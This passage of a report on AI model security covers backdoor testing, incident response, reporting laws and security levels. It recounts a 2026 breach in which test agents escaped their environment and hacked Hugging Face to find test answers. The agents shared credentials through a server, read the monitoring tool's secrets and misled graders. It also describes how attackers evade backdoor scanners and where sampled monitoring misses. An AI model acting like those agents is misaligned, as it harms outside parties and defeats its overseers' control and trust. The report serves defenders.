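In general, if the chance of tampering before the test is p and the test detects a fraction d of tampered models, the chance of tampering after a pass is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd), again assuming no false alarms. The last column below is for a developer that has found an intruder in its training systems and puts the chance of tampering at 30% before the test.

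| Share of tampered models detected | After a pass, starting from 1% | After a pass, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 28% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 18% |
| 88% | 0.12% | 5% |

The bottom row uses the Microsoft scanner's result on fixed replies, which is too optimistic if the attacker is capable. An attacker can run a published scanner on their own poisoned model and adjust the model until it passes. The scanner's detection rate against that attacker may be close to zero, in which case a pass is almost no evidence that the model is clean. A developer should keep some of its tests private, on systems that an intruder in the training cluster can't read.

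A second test that also detects half of the cases would lower the 0.5% to 0.25%, but only if the two tests miss different backdoors. Tests that both depend on memorised poison may well miss the same ones.

A developer should also investigate an alarm before discarding an expensive model, ideally by reproducing the hidden behaviour with the suspected trigger, because most alarms could be false. The scanner was tested on only 13 clean models, and the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 21%. Suppose the scanner has that rate, detects 88% of tampered models, and checks 10,000 models, of which 100 are tampered with. It would flag 88 tampered models and 2,079 clean ones, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

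### Combining tests with training records

Signing training records and rerunning segments of training lower the estimated chance that a model was tampered with, even before it is tested. If these checks ruled out four-fifths of the ways someone could have altered the model, the starting chance would fall from 1% to about 0.2%, and passing the test with a 50% detection rate would bring it to about 0.1%. The real gain may be smaller, because an attacker skilled enough to defeat the records is probably also good at hiding a trigger.

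Testers can also use records to decide where to look. In Lamerton and Roger's audits, nothing worked until the auditors knew whom the model favoured. If comparing the training data with the held-back copy reveals 300 unexplained documents about one politician, testers can try that politician's name, and test odd strings from the documents as possible triggers.

If a developer finds an unexplained restart in the records, they could use Haselhorst and colleagues' method to compare the checkpoints before and after it, treating the earlier one as the clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues did not test this use, and ordinary training between the two checkpoints would also cause differences. But the earlier checkpoint should match the later one much more closely than a public model would, as long as the developer can confirm from the records that nobody had altered it.

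Testing can reveal problems that records don't show, such as a web page that was already poisoned when the developer collected it. If a scanner extracts a strange string from the model, investigators can search the stored data for it, find the source and identify other models trained on the same page.

The records should also cover random numbers, since Goldwasser and colleagues' attack on simple networks changes nothing else in the training. A separate system can generate and sign these numbers before training starts. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest requiring whoever trains the model to prove mathematically that each step was correct, but producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. Rerunning a sample of training segments takes less computation than the proof but gives a weaker guarantee.

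Testers should sign their results together with the fingerprint of the file they tested, and the serving machines should load only that file. Otherwise an intruder can wait for the model to pass and then replace it.

If part of the record is missing and an intruder could have changed the weights during that time, repeating the training from that period is better than doing more tests. On the figures above, a clean result from a test that catches half of cases would lower a 30% chance of tampering only to 18%. Going back to the last verified checkpoint and repeating five days of a 90-day run would take about 6% of the original computation and remove any change the intruder made to the weights in those five days.

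## Responding to a suspected intrusion

A developer that finds signs of an intruder has to stop the damage without destroying the evidence of how far it went. The work usually goes in this order:

1. Preserve the evidence.
2. Establish what the intruder read, copied or changed.
3. Cut off all the intruder's access at once.
4. Replace every credential the intruder could have reached.
5. Decide which checkpoints are still trustworthy.
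6. Inform the authorities and the people affected.

In practice the steps overlap and can conflict. Rebuilding a machine removes the intruder but wipes the evidence on it, and a legal deadline may arrive before anyone knows what the intruder took.

### The Hugging Face breach

The intruders in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 were AI agents running on two OpenAI models, rather than a state group or a person. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, with some safeguards switched off. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release.

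| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator control of an OpenAI server that supplies software packages to test machines. An alert leads responders to the test, but on-call staff advise that they need not stop it. |
| 5–6 July | After the server fails under the load, responders discover the compromise, take it offline and rebuild it. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
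| 11–13 July | Agents operate inside Hugging Face's production systems until Hugging Face cuts their access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who is responsible. |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI leads staff to stop the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were probably responsible. It announces this the next day. |

Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents from 9 July onwards, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026).

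The agents read credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to a later Hugging Face statement, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appear to be connected with the test. The only customer records they read were technical data about searches. They also changed a private code repository, but nobody merged the change into the main program. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets.

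The largest file that OpenAI's report mentions was 731 megabytes, far too small to set off an alarm meant for model weights.

### Watching before acting

Responders should first copy the logs, disks and memory of affected machines to storage the intruder can't write to. OpenAI preserved the contents of its package server on 5 July before rebuilding it. Investigators may also need logs from long before the alarm. OpenAI traced the first file that agents wrote to the server to 20 April, 90 days before the alert of 19 July, so logs kept for only 30 days would have missed the first two months.

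Hugging Face used AI agents to work through the large volume of evidence and reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a vetted model ready before an incident. It has since joined OpenAI's trusted access programme for cyber defence, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. However, defenders who use a hosted model still have to send their logs to another company.

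A state group usually has several ways in, and closing one before finding the others can warn the group that someone is watching. It can then erase its traces, switch to another account or do nothing for six months. Investigators therefore often watch quietly until they think they have found every route, then close them all at once. They should plan this outside the company's normal email and chat. The agents at Hugging Face held working tokens for its messaging system, and a human intruder with those tokens might have read any plan discussed there.

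But watching also gives the intruder time. A thief copying 1 megabyte a second would have about 70% of the compressed 125 GB model after one day. An intruder who has already been reading research notes for months gains little from another day of reading them. Responders should therefore stop a transfer of weights or a change to a training run immediately, even if this warns the intruder, but can keep watching longer if the intruder is only reading.

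Watching intruders before acting is also harder to justify when the attackers are automated. The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that they rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path. Closing paths one by one did not work well here, but quietly watching for a week would have been worse.

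### Why the first clean-up failed

On 5 and 6 July OpenAI removed a shared credential from new research jobs and blocked the vulnerable functions of its package server. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July, then exploited a separate, previously unknown flaw in the same server.

The responders had fixed the flaw they knew about, but they did not understand the whole intrusion. Agents in separate tests had been using the server as a message board to exchange techniques and credentials. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders of the response did not realize this. If they had known, they might have removed the server, as they did after 20 July.

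In a second failure, on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the server. A signing key lets its holder create new credentials that the system accepts as genuine, so revoking stolen credentials one at a time achieves little while the intruder still has the key. Responders should replace signing keys first, then administrator accounts, then the credentials for individual services, using machines the intruder has never controlled.

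The monitoring system's credentials belong on the list too. About two hours and forty minutes after the alert that day, agents began reading 956 stored secrets, some of which belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Staff began stopping the tests almost three hours later. Early on 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and OpenAI later rebuilt the affected cluster, its database and its storage.

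### Deciding which checkpoints to trust

To decide which checkpoints are safe, a developer needs to know the earliest date the intruder could have changed the weights or anything used to train them. A checkpoint saved and signed before that date is safe from this intruder if its fingerprint still matches a record the intruder couldn't edit.

That date tends to get earlier as an investigation continues. OpenAI's responders found a compromised server on 5 July, later dated the takeover to 26 June, and traced the first unexpected file to April. Nobody has suggested that the agents altered a training run through this server. But if an intruder could have done so from 20 April to 19 July, returning to a safe checkpoint would have meant repeating 90 days of training. Backdoor tests alone can't clear the later checkpoints, but a developer could verify some of them by repeating selected segments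 of the training.

Defenders should move suspect checkpoints to isolated storage rather than delete them, because investigators may want to compare them with clean ones. OpenAI had to do something similar with the model behind the attack. Some of the model's training took place while agents were using the message board, and the company found that training had rewarded several of the behaviors the model later showed. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had stopped all work with that family of models and locked down the weights. Six days later, it found another checkpoint from the family still in light use. It also stopped training models derived from the original.

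### What the case shows about detection and attribution

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The agents had moved through its clusters over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alarms so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It also fixed the flaws that had let the agents in.

OpenAI had warnings well before the breach. A team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, and the June alert was correct. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. The responders had an innocent explanation, because a test of hacking ability produces activity that looks like hacking. They could also have mistaken a human intruder's activity in the same environment for part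 of the test.

OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This will sometimes stop an expensive experiment unnecessarily, but it means teams can't leave a suspicious test running just because nobody is sure. The company also says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though it made that judgement with hindsight. Such monitoring wouldn't detect a person who logged in with a stolen password.

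Attribution depended on two companies comparing records. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked them, which is how OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside storage account.

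OpenAI called Hugging Face to compare credentials, which a state attacker would not have done. Without OpenAI's records, Hugging Face might still know only that a capable automated system had attacked it, and many groups could have built one. Schneier thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had been Chinese. Hugging Face reported the breach to the police and published what it knew without guessing at a culprit, which was wise because the obvious guess would have been wrong.

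### What a thief can do with stolen weights

A developer can replace passwords, rebuild machines and restore altered weights from a trusted copy, but it can't undo the theft of model weights, which the thief can copy again within hours.

A thief needs at least 11 processors with 192 GB of memory each just to hold the weights of a 2 TB model. Two servers with eight processors each would leave enough memory to run it. At an illustrative $50,000 per processor, those 16 processors would cost $800,000, which is within the budget RAND gives a criminal syndicate. The compressed 125 GB version would fit on a single processor, if the thief accepted some loss of quality. A thief who wanted to serve millions of users, or run thousands of hacking agents at once, would need many more machines.

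The developer's filters, account bans and later fixes don't affect a stolen copy of the model. A thief can train the copy to drop its trained refusals, using little data compared with the original training run. The thief can also use the copy to search in private for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, then try them on the developer's public service.

A stolen model loses value as other models catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models lag the best models by about four months. Someone who steals a leading model on the day of its release would therefore have about four months before others can download one as good. If the thief takes it six months before release, the advantage lasts about ten months. These are averages for general ability, and open models may take longer to match a particular skill, such as finding software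 flaws. The thief can also keep training the stolen model.

By the time a stolen model has lost much of its value to the thief, anyone can download a model with similar abilities, so the danger remains. If the developer discovers the theft early and the model is good at finding flaws in widely used software, the developer can use its own copy to help the makers of that software find and fix them first. That is a strong reason to tell a government about a theft quickly, even if the law doesn't require it.

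### Duties to report

Customers need to know about a breach soon enough to protect themselves. Hugging Face advised all its users to replace their access tokens before it had finished checking whose data the intruder had reached. OpenAI did not disclose its 2023 forum breach to the public because no customer data was involved. However, new laws require developers to tell governments about some incidents that don't involve customer data.

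California's law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), they must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

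- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, if it "results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

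If a state stole a frontier model and used it quietly for espionage, the first rule would not apply, and the developer would have no duty under this law to report the theft, even if it were certain the theft had happened. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company whose weights had been stolen would have to be careful not to overstate its security.

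The Hugging Face breach is a harder case. It injured nobody, so only the fourth rule seems likely to apply. According to OpenAI's report, during a test of hacking rather than deception, models tried to mislead the automated graders about how they had found their answers. Lawyers could argue about whether that subverted OpenAI's controls and whether it raised catastrophic risk enough for the rule to apply. The public may not learn how such arguments end, because incident reports are exempt from public-records requests and, from 2027, the state will publish only an anonymised yearly summary.

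New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that developers will have to report an incident to a new office in the state's financial regulator within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. According to the National Law Review, the version the governor first signed listed stolen weights among the events that could show an increased risk of critical harm, and so require a report. The amended law uses California's term "critical safety incident", and probably its condition of death or injury too, so a theft that causes neither may no longer count.

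The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It defines these mainly by their consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers, published in 2025, gives companies that sign it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights.

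| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Without undue delay; five days for a serious breach under the code |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the financial regulator | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Stolen weights, no visible harm | No duty to report | Probably no duty after the amendments | Covered by the code for companies that signed it; doubtful under the Act alone |

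A 72-hour reporting deadline can expire while investigators are still watching an intruder. Public disclosure at that point could undo their work, but a confidential report to a regulator doesn't have to, as long as the developer sends it from a system the intruder can't read. California also lets developers amend a report as they learn more, so an unfinished investigation is a poor reason to delay the initial report.

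## Judging whether a developer's security is sufficient

Reporting duties begin after something has gone wrong, but a customer, investor or regulator often has to judge a developer's security from outside before any breach is known. RAND's scale rates security by the attackers it should stop. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and ordinary insiders, and SL4 should stop most routine state operations.

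### Placing a developer on RAND's scale

An assessor first has to decide which sites and systems the rating covers. If a developer keeps its weights at ten sites that meet SL4 and at one partner's site that meets SL2, a thief will target the partner's site, so the weights are protected only to SL2. Training systems need a separate judgement because RAND's levels cover only theft.

The assessor then checks which measures are in place. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) makes this easier at the middle of the scale. It sets out 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders, adapted from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The controls address 31 attack techniques that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND thinks a developer could introduce the controls within six to 12 months.

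Finding out whether the measures work is harder. Going by the definitions of the attacker classes, a realistic test of SL3 would take about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million, which a large developer can easily afford. A test of SL4 would take 100 people, a year and up to $10 million, and the testers would still lack a state's ability to intercept communications. Nobody can hire 1,000 people with secret expertise for several years to test SL5, so a claim to have reached SL5 has to rest mostly on argument.

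Even good test results leave a lot of doubt. If ten independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own list of controls | What the developer says it does | Exceptions and coverage may be missing |
| An independent audit | The controls existed on the day of the audit | An auditor may check the paperwork without attacking anything |
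| An attack by hired testers | How far a team of that size and skill got | Says little about a much stronger team |
| An unannounced detection drill | How long staff took to notice | Covers only the routes the drill used |
| Records of real incidents | How the controls worked under pressure | Leaves out intrusions nobody found |

Outsiders can usually see only the first row and part of the last, though they can also check which of a developer's machines are reachable from the internet. They seldom see test results, the list of exceptions or the number of people who can copy the weights, which would be more informative.

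### Why a list of controls is not a test

NIST's catalogue leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, one control requires two people to authorise whatever commands the organisation chooses. One company might apply it to every command that copies weights and another only to the deletion of backups, and both could truthfully say they have the control. The blanks exist because organisations differ, but an assessor has to read what each one wrote in them.

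Controls also break. If each of the 262 SL3 controls independently had a 99% chance of working on a given day, the chance that all of them worked would be 0.99^262, or about 7%. On average, between two and three would be broken. A developer uses several layers of security so that one failure doesn't matter, but it has to attack its own systems to learn whether the other layers stop an attacker when one fails.

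A company that describes a control simply as "monitoring" may be checking a large share of activity or very little of it. Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI models does both, though it watches models rather than human intruders. According to rud.is, one monitor checks 25% of the important actions by common coding agents inside the company, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which models use tools. If the sampling is random, an agent that made 100 requests in the first group would almost certainly have at least one of them checked. In the second group, the chance is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misbehaving models all happened in the second group.

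Early in 2026, a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking this monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. That is about as much effort as RAND expects from its second-weakest class of attacker, though the tester presumably had Anthropic's cooperation.

Some outside reviews take the developer's security measures as given. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Anthropic shared some non-public evidence, but METR's conclusions depended on the security and monitoring measures being in place as Anthropic had described them.

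A developer that assesses its own security can also choose the standard. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic itself evaluated whether its weights were well protected against non-state attackers. That month, it narrowed the range of attackers the standard covered. According to Anthropic, the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. An assessor who read only the latest policy would miss the change.

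Honest self-assessments can be wrong too. The Next Web reports that Anthropic rated the risk its models posed in February 2026 as very low at the time, but now rates it as low because it had overlooked the platforms its data-labelling vendors used. In another case, AI models in an evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times. According to thezvi, Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted a large search of its records. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, can ask for an external review of the Risk Report but had not done so.

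An assessor shouldn't simply count such failures, though. Anthropic didn't have to publish many of these details, as thezvi points out, and a count would favour companies that find fewer problems or keep quiet about them.

### The reported ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters said, in an account published by Daily Sabah, that it could not verify the report and that neither company immediately answered its questions.

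Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has looked into security at the two companies, supported the lower end of that range. Gupta quotes her in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* as saying the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small Pakistani news site, reports that Anthropic disputed how the assessments had been described and said RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. Gupta gives only a milder reply, in which Anthropic said it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that companies and governments needed to keep cooperating. If RAND had no access, it may have missed controls that would raise the rating or gaps that would lower it. None of the accounts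 explains how RAND reached its conclusion.

The best-supported claim is that the companies fall short of SL4. Anthropic more or less conceded this in its August 2026 Risk Report. It excluded state attackers who use new chains of zero-days from the scope of its protection, and said that no frontier developer, including itself, met the standard needed to stop them. (A chain combines several flaws, each taking the attacker one step further.) The exclusion covers a good deal of ordinary state hacking. RAND's experts estimated that even routine state operations have a better than 80% chance of finding and using a zero-day against an average technology company.

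Anthropic's 2025 policy promised protection against state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but a state that wants a particular company's weights has little reason to limit itself to such techniques.

It is less certain that the two companies fully reach SL3, because that claim rests on Rosen and the two unnamed people. Anthropic's exclusion of "sophisticated insiders" could explain a rating just below SL3. These accounts include no similar published admission from OpenAI and no rating for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic's statement about other developers is an informed opinion, since it can't inspect its competitors' systems.

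In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. If she and the Financial Times' sources are both right, the leading companies have moved up by less than one level in a year and a half, which is slow. In May 2024, RAND (2024) listed several urgent measures, including fewer copies of the weights, fewer people with access and attacks by outside testers, and considered all of them feasible within a year.

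A rating can also become outdated even if the developer's security doesn't change. Anthropic (2026) reports that attackers who use AI can work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. If AI let ten criminals do the work of 100, a developer that had passed an SL3 test would face SL4-scale attacks from groups with SL3 budgets.

### The draft standard for SL5

In the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a non-profit task force tries to work out what the top level would require. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, is a preliminary draft. OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former head of security at Google DeepMind contributed, though the task force notes that contributors may not endorse everything in it. The provisional list of contributors includes nobody from Meta or xAI.

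The draft aims to keep weights and research secret, unaltered and available. It also covers data that an attacker might use to poison a model. It is meant mainly for a developer close to automating AI research, whose best model may be worth more inside the company than as a product.

| Group | Main requirements | What the draft leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network | No outside connections; weights in enclaves, each within one facility, with a hardware limit on outgoing data | How high the limit should be; whether long links between sites can be made safe |
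| Physical | Rooms built to the US standard for secret intelligence, with shielding, interlocking doors and no wireless devices | How much shielding the racks need; whether a company can credibly certify its own rooms |
| Machine | AI processors that run only signed code, keep the host computer out of their memory, encrypt links between chips and resist tampering | Whether such chips will be available in time |
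| Personnel | Five sensitivity levels for staff, with new background checks every 13 to 18 months; two people with the highest level present in protected areas | Whether private vetting is enough; how to vet foreign staff; what privacy laws allow |
| Supply chain | Inspected hardware, checks on suppliers and their subcontractors, and outside data kept apart until someone has screened it | Whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data |

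Engineers could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because they would have to test and sign every program first. The draft allows faster experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, on confined machines without direct access to the weights.

The task force concentrated on work that a developer has to start years in advance. Shielding is much easier to build into a new room than to add later. The draft calls for racks that weaken stray signals by 100 decibels, which lets through one ten-billionth of their power. Chipmakers have to add security features before they finalise a design. For example, the draft calls for the accelerator to control memory isolation, which on NVIDIA's Blackwell processors still depends on a protected environment in the host computer's processor.

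The aim is for developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. That may be too late. The draft itself cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 estimate by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be one or two years from building its own successor.

The rule on enclaves could also prevent developers from training one model across several sites. Enclaves may not connect directly to each other, and any transfer above the limit must travel on encrypted drives. If each training step took ten seconds and a courier carried updates once a day, each site would take 8,640 steps between updates from the others. Current methods exchange updates far more often, so the task force is asking for new methods or for evidence that a network link could be safe.

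The most important issue for an assessor is self-certification. Under the draft, a company's own chief security officer or site manager can accredit its rooms, and the task force asks whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Companies that accredit their own rooms will be under pressure to approve a building they have already paid for.

Version 0.1 also deliberately omits most of the ordinary controls that a high-security system needs, so a developer could follow all of it and still fall short of SL5. Later versions are supposed to add these controls.

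### Which attackers the law has in view

RAND's levels and the SL5 draft are voluntary. Legal requirements, including the security provisions of the US defence authorisation act for 2026, are less specific about attackers.

| Law or guidance | Who has to follow it | Attackers in view | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Non-state outsiders, insiders and any others the developer should expect | State which attackers the security is meant to stop, and take suitable measures |
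| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Internal or external parties, with no level of skill given | Publish and follow a framework that covers protection of unreleased weights against theft and alteration |
| US defence authorisation act for 2026 | The Pentagon, and suppliers through their contracts | Insiders, thieves and those who tamper with systems or supply chains | Develop a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon acquires |
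| NIST's Special Publication 800-53 | US federal agencies; optional for most companies | Whichever the user chooses | Select controls and fill in the blanks |

None of these requires every frontier developer to withstand attacks by a state. The EU code comes closest, because a company whose model would obviously interest foreign intelligence services would find it hard to argue that it did not expect them to attack. SB 53 makes a developer's promises enforceable but lets the developer decide how much to promise. Anthropic says it addresses such legal requirements in documents separate from its Risk Report, so an assessor needs to read both.

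The White House has its own framework for testing the most powerful models before release but does not plan to publish the details, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. The tests cover the cybersecurity risks a model poses to others, so a developer could pass with a harmless model even if its weights were badly protected.

### What stronger security would cost

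Moving above SL3 would mean isolating systems, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access. Rosen expects this to slow work on models and have a real economic cost, according to *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Security experts in the same article blame the current weaknesses on expense, competition and too little government involvement.

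Thiergart wants developers to reach SL5 but thinks they can't simply copy government practice, because slow clearances and strict compartmentalisation would hold the industry back too much. She also says few of the best engineers would move to a remote desert site to work beside the data centre.

A developer can roughly calculate when a slowdown is worth accepting. Suppose stricter security slows research by 10%, so that the developer loses 1.2 months of progress a year, and a theft would erase its ten-month lead over a rival. The slowdown is worth accepting if the security lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least 1.2/10, or 12 percentage points. These numbers are illustrative, but the same reasoning explains why a company that thinks theft is unlikely would refuse the slowdown.

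The calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. If a thief used the model to attack hospitals or power grids, the developer would bear only a small part of the damage, so a company that considers only its own losses will probably spend too little on security. Delays also harm the public if they hold back useful medicines or software.

Some experts doubt that any amount of spending could protect a working system from a top-priority state operation. The SL5 draft avoids part of the problem by banning public services from the isolated network. A developer that followed the draft could use its best model for research on that network, but would have to serve customers from somewhere less secure.

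RAND estimates that a leading cyber power can carry out more than 100 routine operations a year, but only a handful at the highest priority. A developer that can stop most of the routine ones forces the state to spend one of its few highest-priority operations on attacking it. This is a reason to aim for SL4 on models in public use, even if SL5 is out of reach. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends SL4 for the whole industry. The policy does not commit Anthropic to meeting its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

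### Government help and compulsion

Rosen argues that the companies need classified threat assessments and help from government specialists. The SL5 task force notes that private companies can't run full government background checks on their staff, and that they lack access to the strongest encryption devices and the trusted chip suppliers available to government contractors. When Anthropic announced its new policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's view that robust protection against states was not yet possible and would need help from the national security community.

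Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, thinks that help is not enough. According to Gupta, she said the companies "could do a lot more and should frankly be required to". Competition is a good argument for such a requirement. A company that accepts a 10% slowdown alone falls behind its rivals, but if all of them have to accept it, none gains an advantage. The argument is weaker when the rivals are foreign, because the rule would not apply to them.

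Anthropic (2026) has proposed making frontier developers answer to a government agency with the authority to act on the results of their risk tests. The proposal covers catastrophic risks generally, so Anthropic isn't necessarily endorsing compulsory security levels. Thiergart instead suggests rewarding developers that reach a given security level, for example with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules.

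RAND warned in 2024 that its benchmarks were guidelines and should not become part of a compliance regime. If a law copied the list, companies could meet its wording without being secure, and legislators would have to amend it whenever attackers changed their methods. A regulator could avoid much of this by requiring independent testers to attack the developer's systems regularly, at least on the scale of an SL3 operation, and by requiring the developer to provide a confidential list of every exception to its controls. For SL4, government testers could supply some of the methods that a private team lacks.

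Closer government involvement has risks for developers and their customers. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, partly because unauthorised people had reportedly gained access to restricted models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. Defenders who had been using the models to find flaws also lost access.

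### Whether open models make secrecy less valuable

The same article argues that adversaries will eventually obtain advanced AI anyway, so as many defenders as possible should have it first, even if some criminals benefit. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, made a related argument in a July 2026 letter opposing a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argued that such models let more people find and fix flaws, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Hugging Face's use of an open model during its own breach supports their argument.

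Open models also limit the value of a stolen model. Moonshot says its best open model, Kimi K3, trails the leading closed models overall but beats some of them on certain tasks. If a free model will match a stolen one within about four months, as Epoch AI's average suggests, a thief gains less and a developer has less reason to pay for years of protection. The EU code already takes this into account by exempting a model from its security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one.

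But four months can be a long time if a model is unusually good at breaking into computers, because software makers need that time to fix the flaws it can find. An unreleased model may also be much further ahead than the average suggests. So the argument from openness is a stronger reason to relax protection for older models than for the newest ones.

It justifies weak protection of training even less. Thiergart expects sabotage to become more tempting as rivals catch up, because an attacker who no longer needs to copy a model may still want to delay or corrupt the next one. A developer that publishes its weights can stop guarding copies of them, but it still has to keep intruders out of its training runs and let users check that the file they download is the one it released.
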